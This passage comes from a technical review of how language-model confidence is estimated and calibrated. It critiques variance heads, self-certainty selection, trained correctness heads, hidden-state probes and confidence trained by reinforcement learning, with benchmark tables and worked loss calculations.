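Xu and colleagues define σ² as uncertainty about the centre of the belief. To learn σ², a network would need data showing how far the centre is from where it should be. The Gaussian negative log-likelihood uses such data, because it compares each outcome with the predicted mean and variance. The ranking loss has no likelihood term, and no training example shows where the centre of a belief should be.

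The scale of the variance is also arbitrary. If the developer multiplies the margin and all the variances by 10, every loss in the table becomes ten times as large, and the network still chooses the same answers. Whether a variance of 0.02 is low therefore depends on the margin.

The label determines the variance. If the developer relabelled every training puzzle so that the tempting answer counted as correct, training would push the variance of "west" towards zero, even though the text would still contain the same contradictions.

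The negative of the variance thus acts as a classifier score, and choosing the lowest variance is the same as choosing the highest score. The ranking loss is a rescaled version of the hinge loss, a standard classifier loss used to train support vector machines. If the score is defined as s = 1 − 2σ²/m, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − s) for a correct hypothesis and max(0, 1 + s) for a wrong one. Multiplying both by m/2 gives the two parts of the ranking loss.

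This matters for calibration because the hinge loss is a poor source of probabilities. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"*, point out that the best score under this loss shows only whether the probability is above or below one half. The same holds for DRN's variance. If a hypothesis has probability p of being correct and m = 1, a variance v between 0 and 1 has an expected loss of

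p × v + (1 − p) × (1 − v) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)v

For p = 0.9 this is 0.1 + 0.8v, and for p = 0.6 it is 0.4 + 0.2v. Both are lowest at v = 0, so an ideal head gives the same variance to an answer that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time. If three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the best variance for each is 1, so the variances don't show which is most probable. A real head never reaches this ideal, so its variances may still be graded and carry some information. But the loss doesn't reward this, whereas the proper scoring rules used for correctness heads do.

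Xu and colleagues interpret the variance differently. They think contradictory evidence keeps a belief from settling into a stable state with low variance, so the trap answer ends up with high variance. The network may learn this, since contradiction may be the best available clue that a hypothesis is wrong. They support their interpretation with one puzzle, in which the evidence for the trap answer contradicted itself and the answer's variance was high, and with a plot of the two beliefs moving apart. The plot is weak support because one of the loss terms directly pushes the beliefs apart.

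A better test would vary the contradiction while keeping the correct answer the same. City A shows why this is needed. Most of its statements associate it with Chile, which counts against "east", the correct answer. If DRN gives "east" a low variance, it has learned which evidence is decisive, which is useful but different from measuring how consistent the evidence is.

### Results on puzzles with the same kind of trap

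Xu and colleagues tested DRN on LCR-1000, their set of 1,000 puzzles. On the held-out puzzles, DRN with DistilBERT answered 87.4% correctly, compared with 72.2% for an ordinary classifier built on the same language model. With the larger BERT, the scores were 88.9% and 81.8%, so DRN's advantage fell from 15.2 percentage points to 7.1. If every puzzle has two options, as the City A puzzle does, guessing would score 50%.

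These are good results for a method of choosing answers, but even in distribution, the answer with the lowest variance was wrong about one time in eight.

To find out where the gain came from, they removed parts of the loss from the DistilBERT version:

| Version | Accuracy on LCR-1000 |
|---|---|
| DRN with all three loss terms | 87.4% |
| Without the term that separates beliefs | 84.5% |
| Without the term that guides the search for evidence | 83.2% |
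| Ranking loss only | 81.1% |
| Ordinary classifier | 72.2% |

With the ranking loss alone, DRN keeps 8.9 of the 15.2 points. Xu and colleagues take this as confirmation that minimising uncertainty is the main reason for DRN's success. But this version still searches the text repeatedly for evidence, while the ordinary classifier has only a single linear output layer, so the comparison changes both the architecture and the loss. Training DRN's architecture with the ordinary classifier's loss would separate their effects. If accuracy stayed near 81%, the repeated search would explain the improvement.

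The most striking result is on LCR-10, the ten harder, handmade puzzles, where Mistral-7B solved two on its own and eight with the variance head. The exact 95% confidence intervals for accuracy are 2.5% to 55.6% without the head and 44.4% to 97.5% with it. Since both systems faced the same puzzles, a paired comparison is more informative. If the head corrected six answers and spoiled none, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If it corrected eight and spoiled two, the probability is 11%. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

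It's also unclear what the head learned. If each of the ten puzzles has two options, a rule that always rejects Mistral's own answer would score exactly 80%. A head trained on puzzles in which the tempting answer is wrong could learn something close to that rule. Mistral got no training on such puzzles, so the comparison shows the value of the training as much as that of the variance.

Other scores on LCR-10 also suggest that training on the trap matters a great deal. The ordinary DistilBERT classifier solved six of the ten puzzles, more than any of six much larger language models that Xu and colleagues tested in 2025. After seeing three examples, those models solved between one (Qwen3-235B) and five (Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). DRN solved eight with DistilBERT and nine with BERT. With only ten puzzles, a difference of one or two between systems means little.

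### Transfer to other benchmarks

Problems with other kinds of difficulty are a harder test of the principle. Xu and colleagues applied the DistilBERT version, trained only on their puzzles, to four public benchmarks: TruthfulQA, LogiQA, ReClor (logical reading questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text).

| Benchmark | Chance | Original DistilBERT | DRN | Lowest-variance answer wrong |
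|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 22.6% | 24.1% | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| LogiQA | 25% | 23.3% | 30.1% | 69.9% |
| ReClor | 25% | 24.6% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 24.1% | 29.5% | 70.5% |

The chance level for TruthfulQA comes from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which notes that the benchmark's questions have 2 to 13 options each. The other three benchmarks have four options per question.

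DRN beat chance on all four benchmarks, though by only about five points on three of them. Its 30.1% on LogiQA is close to BERT's 32.1%, but mainly because BERT was weak there too. *LogiQA* (2020), which reports the BERT score, puts human performance at 86%. On ReClor, *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text* (2021) lists 49.8% for a large version of BERT. Both BERT models had the advantage of training on the benchmark they were tested on, so they aren't a fair standard for DRN.

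The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. The original DistilBERT had never learned to answer multiple-choice questions and, as expected, scored within two points of chance everywhere. DRN had learned to answer them from hundreds of puzzles, so its gain of 23.6 points on TruthfulQA combines the effect of that training with the effect of the architecture and the loss. The right comparison would have been an ordinary classifier trained on the same puzzles. Xu and colleagues had already built one, but their transfer results don't include it. If it also scored 45% on TruthfulQA, the variance would explain almost none of the gain.

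TruthfulQA can also be answered partly from style, because correct answers are worded differently from wrong ones. For example, *Judging by the cover* reports that 25% of true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. A score of 47.7% is therefore possible without any reasoning about the question.

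This doesn't show that DRN relied on such clues. It never trained on TruthfulQA, so it could use them only if the puzzles it trained on had similar ones. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the response from the benchmark's creators, reports that their tests in 2021 and 2022 suggested models made little use of the clues. They have since released a version with two options per question, matched where possible in length and format. Testing DRN on that version, and again with the questions hidden, would show how much of the gain remains.

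DRN's only large gain came on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular misconceptions. If DRN had learned to weigh evidence in general, we would expect it to improve clearly on LogiQA and ReClor too, since they test logical reasoning. It may instead have learned to distrust tempting answers, which helps most when those answers are wrong.

### What these results imply about calibration

These figures all measure the accuracy of the answers DRN chose. Xu and colleagues don't report accuracy at different levels of variance, so the paper doesn't show whether an answer with a variance of 0.02 is more reliable than one with a variance of 0.3. The accuracies show only how well the variance ranks the answers to a single question.

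Suppose a developer fits a map from variance to probability on LCR-1000. The network's chosen answers there would get an average probability of about 87%, matching its accuracy. For the same map to stay calibrated on LogiQA, the average would have to fall to about 30%, so the variances would have to rise sharply. That may happen, but the ranking loss doesn't train the network to do this, because it applies only to the training puzzles. If the variances stayed as low as they were on LCR-1000, the map would overstate the accuracy by about 57 percentage points.

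Low accuracy also limits discrimination. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculates the highest possible AUROC for a model that reliably answers some multiple-choice questions correctly and guesses the rest at random. No score computed from the model's own output can separate its correct guesses from its incorrect ones. A model with 30.1% accuracy on four-option questions would reliably answer about 7% of them, and its AUROC could not exceed about 0.61. With 87.4% accuracy on two-option questions, the limit is about 0.93. DRN's errors may be less random, but if its LogiQA answers are mostly guesses, even an ideal variance could separate right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

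The paper therefore supports the claim that choosing the lowest-variance answer usually gives the correct one on puzzles with a familiar kind of trap. It does not settle whether a low variance means an answer is reliable, though on all four unfamiliar benchmarks the lowest-variance answer was wrong more than half the time. The variance of each chosen answer on each benchmark would be enough to settle this, without new training.

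### Choosing by the model's own certainty

Other systems apply the same rule without training a head. In *ODAR*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) score each candidate by its surprisal, which is high when the model gave its tokens low probabilities, and add a penalty for the variance of surprisal from token to token. They argue that the penalty filters out epistemic uncertainty. But if a model gives every token of a wrong answer a probability of 0.9, that variance is zero and the average surprisal is low, so the answer scores well. ODAR averaged 89.6% on 23 benchmarks, compared with 83.6% for majority voting. ODAR also combines two language models and sends harder questions to the slower one, so the gain doesn't show how much the variance penalty contributes.

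A more widely used score is self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduced in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. It measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from uniform, averaged over the tokens of a response. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_V, the value at one position is

−(1/V) × Σ log(V × pⱼ)

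If the only possible tokens were "west" and "east", self-certainty would be 0 for equal probabilities and 0.51 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, whichever word had the 0.9. Self-certainty measures how concentrated a model's probability is on one answer, and the association with Chile may concentrate it on the wrong one.

Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty with Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a set of competition problems. Choosing the most self-certain of eight responses raised accuracy to 54.6%, from 48.0% for a single response in which the model always took its most probable token. A majority vote of the same eight responses did better, at 58.6%. With 64 responses the gap widened, with 56.7% for the most self-certain response and 63.4% for the majority vote. More candidates mean more chances that a wrong answer has an unusually high score. This effect was much stronger when they averaged self-certainty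 over all the responses that gave the same answer and chose the answer with the highest average. Accuracy then fell from 46.9% with eight responses to 32.9% with 64, because a single confident response could give a rare answer the highest average.

Self-certainty did help when Kang and colleagues combined it with voting. Giving more votes to the more certain responses brought accuracy with 64 responses to 64.1%, slightly above plain majority voting.

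In *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (March 2026) chose between single steps of reasoning rather than whole answers. At each step, their system samples two, four or eight continuations, keeps the one with the highest self-certainty and continues from there, for up to 40 steps. They tested it on five small Qwen and Llama models, using 500 MATH problems and 100 grade-school word problems. The method consistently beat a single response and, in several cases, matched or beat majority voting with a similar number of tokens. It also worked on a Danish translation of the word problems, where one model's accuracy rose to as much as four times that of a single response.

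On 100 MATH problems with the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, Legrand and colleagues sampled 16 continuations per step and varied how many steps they selected over. Accuracy was highest when they selected only during the first few steps, and lower when they selected along the whole path. They suggest that too much selection for confidence produces brittle or degenerate reasoning. This is plausible because selecting over 40 steps means choosing among up to 640 continuations, compared with 48 over three steps, which gives far more chances to pick text with high confidence for the wrong reasons. On paths that led to correct answers, there was also less certainty left to gain after the first few steps. The experiment used one model and few problems, so the best number of steps is uncertain.

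They also found that correct reasoning had higher self-certainty from the earliest steps. However, early certainty may not indicate sound reasoning. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes reasoning that settles on a single path almost at once, either because the question is trivial or because the model has accepted a flawed premise. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, looked at how confidence changes instead of where it starts. In their experiments on competition mathematics, confidence tended to rise during correct reasoning and to rise less or fall during incorrect reasoning.

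These findings can all be true of different problems. Early certainty is a good sign when a model usually starts in the right direction, as it may on ordinary mathematics. On a puzzle like City A, the most obvious first step is wrong, so selecting for early certainty could make the error more likely. DRN has an advantage here because its variance is a classifier score that, unlike self-certainty, can be trained on labels to mark the tempting answer as wrong.

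Althoubi ran the broadest test of whether using confidence improves on majority voting. He used eight open models and five benchmarks, with eight responses per question, and weighted the votes by confidence in seven ways. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat a plain majority vote significantly after correction for the number of tests. The weighted vote differed from the plain one in only 1.5% of cases. These results don't rule out that choosing the single most confident answer would do better, but the results of Kang and colleagues make that unlikely where answers are easy to compare.

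A signal's meaning can also change with how the model is used. Althoubi fitted a weighted combination of six confidence signals for Qwen3, which can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. In the eight-billion-parameter model, a higher probability for the answer token counted in favour of the answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. One explanation is that the written reasoning has already settled the answer, so the probability mostly reflects that earlier choice.

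The combination transferred poorly to new problems. Althoubi fitted it on MATH problems and compared it with simple agreement among the eight responses. The combination ranked answers slightly better on average when the comparison included MATH, but it had no advantage on the four other benchmarks. Transfer between models damaged calibration more than ranking. A combination fitted on Gemma 3 and applied to Olmo 3 had an expected calibration error of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo 3. Most transferred combinations still ranked answers well.

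## Heads trained on labels of correct and incorrect reasoning

Althoubi's combination of confidence signals had only six inputs. A correctness head uses far more of the language model's internal state and is trained on thousands of answers or steps labelled right or wrong. Researchers often call such heads "uncertainty heads", but the loss trains them as error classifiers. Of the well-tested methods, they are the most similar to a variance head, since both output one number that is meant to be low when the answer is right. A correctness head learns this relationship directly from labels, so it should be more likely than a variance head to maintain it on new problems.

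In an early example, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) trained a head to predict, from a question alone, the probability that the model knows the answer. Because the head makes its prediction before the model answers, it estimates how often the model would answer that question correctly, rather than whether a particular answer is correct. It worked well on familiar tasks and generalised partly to others, but its calibration was worse on new tasks. Later studies also find that when the task changes, either ranking or calibration can fail while the other holds up.

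### From false claims to faulty steps

Shelmanov and colleagues built a head that scores individual claims in biographies, such as that a singer won 20 Grammy Awards. GPT-4o split the model's text into claims and labelled each as supported, unsupported or unknown. Labelling the answers to 3,300 prompts cost about $100. For each token, the head takes as input every layer's attention weights on a few preceding tokens and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A small transformer processes these values, averages the result over the claim's tokens and passes it to a classifier trained with log loss.

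The head's lower scores on other topics need correcting because a smaller share of the claims there are false. A rough correction is to express each score as a percentage of the distance from random guessing to a perfect score. The head reaches 52% on biographies, but only 25% on landmarks, its worst new topic, and 41% on films, its best, so the smaller share of false claims doesn't explain all of the drop.

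*Reasoning with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to steps of reasoning. The usual tool is a process reward model (PRM), a separate language model trained to score each step of a solution. PRMs typically have billions of parameters, while this head has 9.8 million and reads values that the model generating the solution computes anyway.

To train it, they took 10,800 maths problems from PRM800K, a dataset made for training PRMs, and had the language model Qwen3-8B write three solutions to each, about 32,000 in all. A judge then marked every step as correct or incorrect. The judge was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, in one version and Qwen3-8B itself in the other. They gave the judge the reference answer in both versions, so even the labels in the second, which is called self-supervised, contain information that Qwen3-8B didn't have when it solved the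 problems.

The method is now called ReProbe and was accepted at ACL 2026, a conference on language technology. According to MBZUAI's *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026), ReProbe can take hidden states as input instead of attention weights and token scores. It ran 2.6 to 25 times faster than the PRMs in beam search, which builds several partial solutions in parallel and keeps the best.

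### How well the heads detect faulty steps

Ni and colleagues trained the heads only on maths and tested them on maths, planning and question answering. They scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the head flags. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would give a PR-AUC equal to the share of steps that are wrong. The table compares both heads with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM with the best overall average. The last column shows how often DeepSeek-R1, which also labelled the test steps, agreed with human annotators.

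| Benchmark | Random guessing | Head, own labels | Head, DeepSeek labels | PRM | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.173 | 0.529 | 0.465 | 0.531 | 95.3% (on PRM800K) |
| GSM8K | 0.061 | 0.594 | 0.616 | 0.702 | – |
| ProofNet (proofs) | 0.153 | 0.260 | 0.243 | 0.310 | 87.1% |
| Trip planning | 0.524 | 0.735 | 0.740 | 0.711 | 93.1% |
| Meeting planning | 0.588 | 0.779 | 0.802 | 0.757 | 95.7% |
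| Calendar planning | 0.486 | 0.779 | 0.786 | 0.745 | 91.1% |
| StrategyQA | 0.116 | 0.394 | 0.395 | 0.334 | 95.9% |
| ScienceQA | 0.125 | 0.404 | 0.361 | 0.429 | 99.3% |
| Average, maths | 0.129 | 0.461 | 0.441 | 0.514 | |
| Average, planning and questions | 0.368 | 0.618 | 0.617 | 0.595 | |

The PRM is better on maths, and the heads are slightly better on the unfamiliar tasks despite being about 750 times smaller. About half of all planning steps are wrong, so even random guessing scores well on them, and the heads' higher average outside maths doesn't mean that they work better there. With the same correction as above, the self-labelled head covers 43% of the distance from random guessing to a perfect score on MATH, 44% to 57% on the three planning tasks and about 32% on the two question sets. Its ability to rank steps therefore carried over to planning with no visible loss, which is the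 best evidence in this literature that a small head can generalise.

The judge's mistakes make these scores less reliable. On ProofNet, it disagreed with the human annotators on 13% of steps, although only 15% of steps count as wrong. If many of the disagreements were correct steps that the judge marked as wrong, the head may have been right about some of the "errors" it missed. The trip-planning check used only 102 steps, so the 95% interval for the judge's accuracy there is roughly 86% to 97%.

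A head trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels might also score well by learning that model's labelling tendencies, because the same model labelled the test answers. This effect is probably small, since the self-labelled head did equally well outside maths.

### Choosing the least uncertain solution

The heads can also select answers. Ni and colleagues sampled ten solutions per problem (five for planning) and kept the one whose most uncertain step was the least uncertain. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen solutions on the unfamiliar tasks. The paper reports an average of 56.1% for perfect selection, but the five figures for it average 62.1%.

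| Selection rule | Trips | Meetings | Calendar | StrategyQA | ScienceQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 8.1% | 5.5% | 23.5% | 86.8% | 92.7% | 43.3% |
| Head, DeepSeek labels | 17.2% | 7.0% | 26.0% | 88.6% | 96.9% | 47.1% |
| Head, own labels | 9.4% | 6.5% | 31.0% | 88.6% | 97.1% | 46.5% |
| Best PRM on these tasks | 9.1% | 4.0% | 30.0% | 87.3% | 95.8% | 45.2% |
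| Most probable solution | 20.6% | 5.5% | 31.0% | 84.1% | 96.0% | 47.4% |
| Fewest steps | 23.4% | 7.0% | 22.5% | 85.9% | 96.3% | 47.0% |
| Perfect selection | 36.2% | 16.0% | 60.5% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 62.1% |

With DeepSeek labels, the least uncertain solution was wrong 83% of the time on trips, 93% on meetings and 74% on calendars. The head couldn't have avoided most of these errors, because often none of the five solutions was right. But a user who sees only the chosen solution needs a warning in those cases, and accuracy after selection doesn't measure whether the head's uncertainty score is high enough to provide one.

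Two rules that need no training did as well on average. Picking the solution with the fewest steps reached 47.0% accuracy, and picking the one the model gave the highest probability reached 47.4%. The second rule also favours short solutions, since every extra token lowers the solution's probability. When Ni and colleagues averaged over tokens, which removes this advantage, accuracy dropped to 43.6%, about the same as with no selection.

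Length may explain part of the head's gain too, because a solution with more steps has more chances to contain a bad one. It doesn't explain the gain on StrategyQA, where the head beat both simple rules by about three points or more.

In another experiment, the head chose among five candidates at every step. Its accuracy averaged 49.9% over all eight benchmarks, compared with 48.8% for the best PRM. However, generating a single solution normally, without any selection, averaged 59.8%. To get varied candidates, the researchers had made the model's choice of words much more random, which probably lowered accuracy more than the selection raised it. The experiment supports using the head in place of a PRM, but not using either to select steps in this way.

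The head and the PRM seem to detect partly different errors. A logistic regression on both scores reached 0.613 on MATH, compared with 0.586 for the PRM alone (a version trained on PRM800K) and 0.529 for the self-labelled head. Ni and colleagues report this combination only for maths.

### Ranking results leave calibration open

None of these evaluations measures calibration. AUROC, PR-AUC and selection among solutions all depend only on the order of the scores. MBZUAI describes ReProbe's output as the probability that a step is correct, but the three settings it lists (detecting wrong steps, choosing among solutions and beam search) test how well the output ranks steps or solutions.

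The judge labelled 6% of Qwen3-8B's steps wrong on GSM8K and 59% on meeting planning. For a maths-trained head to be calibrated on both, its average estimate of error would have to be about ten times as high on meeting planning as on GSM8K. The estimate may rise that much, since the head's inputs change with the task, but the head's PR-AUC would be equally good if it didn't. Comparing the head's average estimates on the two tasks would therefore show a lot about its calibration.

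Even calibrated step scores don't give a calibrated score for the final answer. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being correct. Its worst step has a score of 0.95, but the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Errors in real solutions aren't independent, and a model sometimes reaches the right answer through a wrong step, so the developer would need to fit a separate map from the worst-step score to the probability that the answer is right.

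### Probes that read hidden states

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* measures calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. It studies reasoning models, which write long chains of thought that often reach several intermediate answers before the final one. The researchers split each chain where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signal a new attempt, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the intermediate answer from each part and mark it correct or incorrect. They then trained a probe, a very small correctness head, on the hidden state at the end of each part. In many cases the best probe was just a weighted sum of the hidden state's values, converted to a number between 0 and 1.

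The loss makes it less obvious that this number is a probability. Most intermediate answers of a strong model are correct, so the researchers gave correct answers a weight k in the log loss to balance the two classes. If a share p of the answers with a given hidden state is correct, the output with the lowest expected loss is

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

When 80% of the answers are correct, k = 0.25 gives full balance, and the best output for p = 0.8 is 0.5. The researchers adjusted the weight by trial and error, and calibration on familiar problems was still good. Across six reasoning models and four benchmarks, the expected calibration error was below 0.1 in 18 of 24 cases and between 0.10 and 0.14 in the other six.

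For one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they also tested the probes trained on GSM8K, MATH and KnowLogic, each on the benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. KnowLogic consists of synthetic logic puzzles. The other three benchmarks are maths problems, and AIME is the hardest. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark it is tested on | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.67, 0.07 |
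| GSM8K | – | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | – | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | – |

Probes transfer between GSM8K and MATH with almost no loss in performance. On AIME, they are still informative but poorly calibrated, probably because the problems are harder and the probes' average confidence didn't fall as much as accuracy did. The logic-trained probe ranks AIME answers about as well as the probe trained on AIME (0.81 against 0.80), but its calibration error is three times as large.

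When probes trained on maths are tested on logic puzzles, by contrast, ECE stays low, at 0.08 and 0.10, while AUROC drops to 0.63 and 0.56. The low ECE means little here, because a constant score near the average accuracy would also achieve it. A developer with some labelled AIME answers could recalibrate the probabilities on AIME, but no recalibration would make the GSM8K probe useful on the logic puzzles.

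The probes can predict correctness before the answer exists. On MATH, accuracy peaked at 79% with the hidden state from the end of a part, and was 14 points lower with the hidden state from a tenth of the way through. The probe has no finished answer to verify that early, so it must be using something else, perhaps how hard the problem is or how promising the approach looks. Measuring AUROC among problems of similar difficulty would help to separate these two explanations. The difference hardly matters for saving computation, since stopping the model once the probe's score was high enough cut the number of tokens by up to 24% without lowering accuracy.

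*Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2026) does not train a head. Its method, Clue, takes the difference between the hidden states at the start and end of the reasoning, and checks whether it is closer to the average for correct solutions or for incorrect ones. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a majority vote over the 16 solutions Clue ranked highest got 70.0% of the problems right (21 of 30), compared with 56.7% (17 of 30) for a majority vote over 64 solutions. Like ReProbe's selection results, this result measures how well the method ranks solutions.

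### Confidence that the model states itself

A developer can also do without a separate head and train the language model to write down a probability after its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. Their reward is

Y − (q − Y)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and q is the stated probability. The first term rewards correctness and the second is the Brier score.

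For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the stated probability q is p, and equals p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² increases with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Answers that are certainly wrong, with q = 0, are easy to calibrate but have an expected reward of 0.

Log loss wouldn't work in its place, because a deliberate error with q = 0 would earn 0, while an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average.

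Damani and colleagues call the method RLCR. They used it to train the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, once on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and once on maths problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correctness alone and then added correctness heads. One was a linear probe on its final layer, and the others were full seven-billion-parameter classifiers trained with log loss or squared error. In the table, "New" is the average over five or six other benchmarks.

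| Method | Trained on | ECE, familiar | ECE, new | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, new | Brier score, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | HotpotQA | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Classifier, log loss | HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Classifier, squared error | HotpotQA | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| RLCR | HotpotQA | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Linear probe | Maths | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
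| Classifier, log loss | Maths | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Classifier, squared error | Maths | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| RLCR | Maths | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| RLCR after a warm-up on written examples | Maths | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

On new benchmarks, all the correctness heads in both halves of the table had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would get, although they had been trained with proper scoring rules and were reasonably calibrated on familiar questions. The classifiers are several hundred times larger than ReProbe, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause. They did, however, lack labelled answers from other kinds of problem.

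RLCR held up better, especially after training on HotpotQA, where its AUROC hardly changed. After training on maths, only the version with the warm-up beat the constant 50%, but it answered 43.8% of the new questions correctly, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on new tasks is often still high in absolute terms. The averages also combine reasoning benchmarks with tests of obscure facts, so they don't measure performance on unfamiliar reasoning alone.

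It is uncertain why RLCR generalises better. The model writes an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating q, and omitting the analysis raised ECE on new benchmarks from 0.21 to 0.26. Without RLCR's reward, ECE was 0.39 even with a written analysis, so the reward seems to matter more. Damani and colleagues also suggest that the model benefits from using the same internal representations to solve problems and judge its answers, and from having to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training.

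Their work also offers a check for overconfidence that needs no labels. If a question has only one right answer, a model's stated probabilities for its different answers should add up to at most 1. RLCR's sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on new benchmarks.

### What the confidence score should predict

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state two probabilities. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, much as the head trained by Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did. The training target for this estimate is the share of correct answers among several attempts at the problem. After answering, the model estimates the chance that its answer is right, and the target is whether that answer is correct.

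To test whether this matching matters, they trained another version with the two targets swapped. They trained both versions on maths problems with numerical answers (BigMathDigits). The table gives the ECE of the probability stated after answering, for models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | 7B, swapped | 7B, matched | 30B, swapped | 30B, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits (familiar) | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
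| GPQA (science) | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.143 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.256 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.529 | 0.296 | 0.536 | 0.399 |

The smaller model is a case of underspecification. Its two versions are about equally well calibrated on familiar problems, with the swapped one slightly ahead, but their errors on SimpleQA are 0.53 and 0.30. Testing only on BigMathDigits would have given a developer no reason to prefer the version that does better on SimpleQA.

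On every benchmark except SimpleQA, the gap is larger for the 30-billion-parameter model, but its two versions may differ in more than their targets. Finlay and colleagues describe a first training stage that lasted 100 of the 500 steps for the matched version and 400 for the swapped one. They also used the same BigMathDigits questions to choose a checkpoint and to report results, so the figures in the first row are probably somewhat too favorable, a problem the other rows don't have.

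Matching the targets improved the stated probabilities much more than the ranking. On GPQA, the only one of the three new benchmarks that mainly requires reasoning, AUROC went from 0.600 to 0.585 for the smaller model and from 0.725 to 0.731 for the larger. The smaller model got 38% of these four-option questions right. Althoubi calculates that a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know could reach an AUROC of at most about 0.73 at that accuracy, so the benchmark's difficulty doesn't fully explain the 0.585. The smaller model's probabilities are about right on average but do little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

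Finlay and colleagues hypothesize that estimating in advance its chances of answering correctly leads the model to attend to cues such as the problem's field and format, which later help it judge answers in unfamiliar fields. They say this hypothesis needs a more direct test.

### Is confidence the same in every domain?

In the article by MBZUAI, Artem Shelmanov, who helped lead the work on ReProbe, attributes its success outside maths to its reliance on confidence, which he calls "more or less universal across domains". On this view, PRMs learn what good mathematics looks like, while ReProbe detects uncertainty, which looks similar whatever the topic.

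The planning results fit this explanation, as does an experiment in which Shelmanov and colleagues added training data from six more topics to the biographies. Scores on the remaining topic rose by at most 0.02, as we would expect if the head had already learned from the biographies most of what the topics have in common.

But other correctness heads failed to transfer. The maths-trained probes were poor at ranking answers to logic puzzles, and the heads that Damani and colleagues trained on maths had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.57 on new benchmarks. The heads' inputs may explain part of the difference. The probes take hidden states as input, which carry a lot of information about the subject matter, while the heads of Ni and colleagues use attention weights and token scores. Training both kinds on the same maths problems and testing them on the same logic puzzles would show how much the inputs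 matter. The evidence so far supports only the claim that some heads rank well on some new tasks.

It's also doubtful that the heads transfer by detecting confidence in the ordinary sense. Ni and colleagues tested nine untrained measures of confidence, including the probability of a step and agreement among alternative steps. On the unfamiliar tasks, these averaged between 0.369 and 0.418, compared with 0.368 for random guessing and about 0.62 for the trained heads. The internal state may contain hesitation that never reaches the output, as Shelmanov could reply, but then the head has learned a particular internal pattern from maths labels, and researchers would have to test on each new task whether that pattern means the same thing.

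Even a universal signal of hesitation wouldn't ensure calibration, because the same degree of hesitation can correspond to different accuracy on arithmetic and on trip planning. It would also miss errors that the model makes without hesitating, as it might if it answers "west" in the City A puzzle because of the association with Chile. A head trained on labels can learn to catch such errors, but only if the training problems include misleading ones.

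## Reward and value models that output a variance

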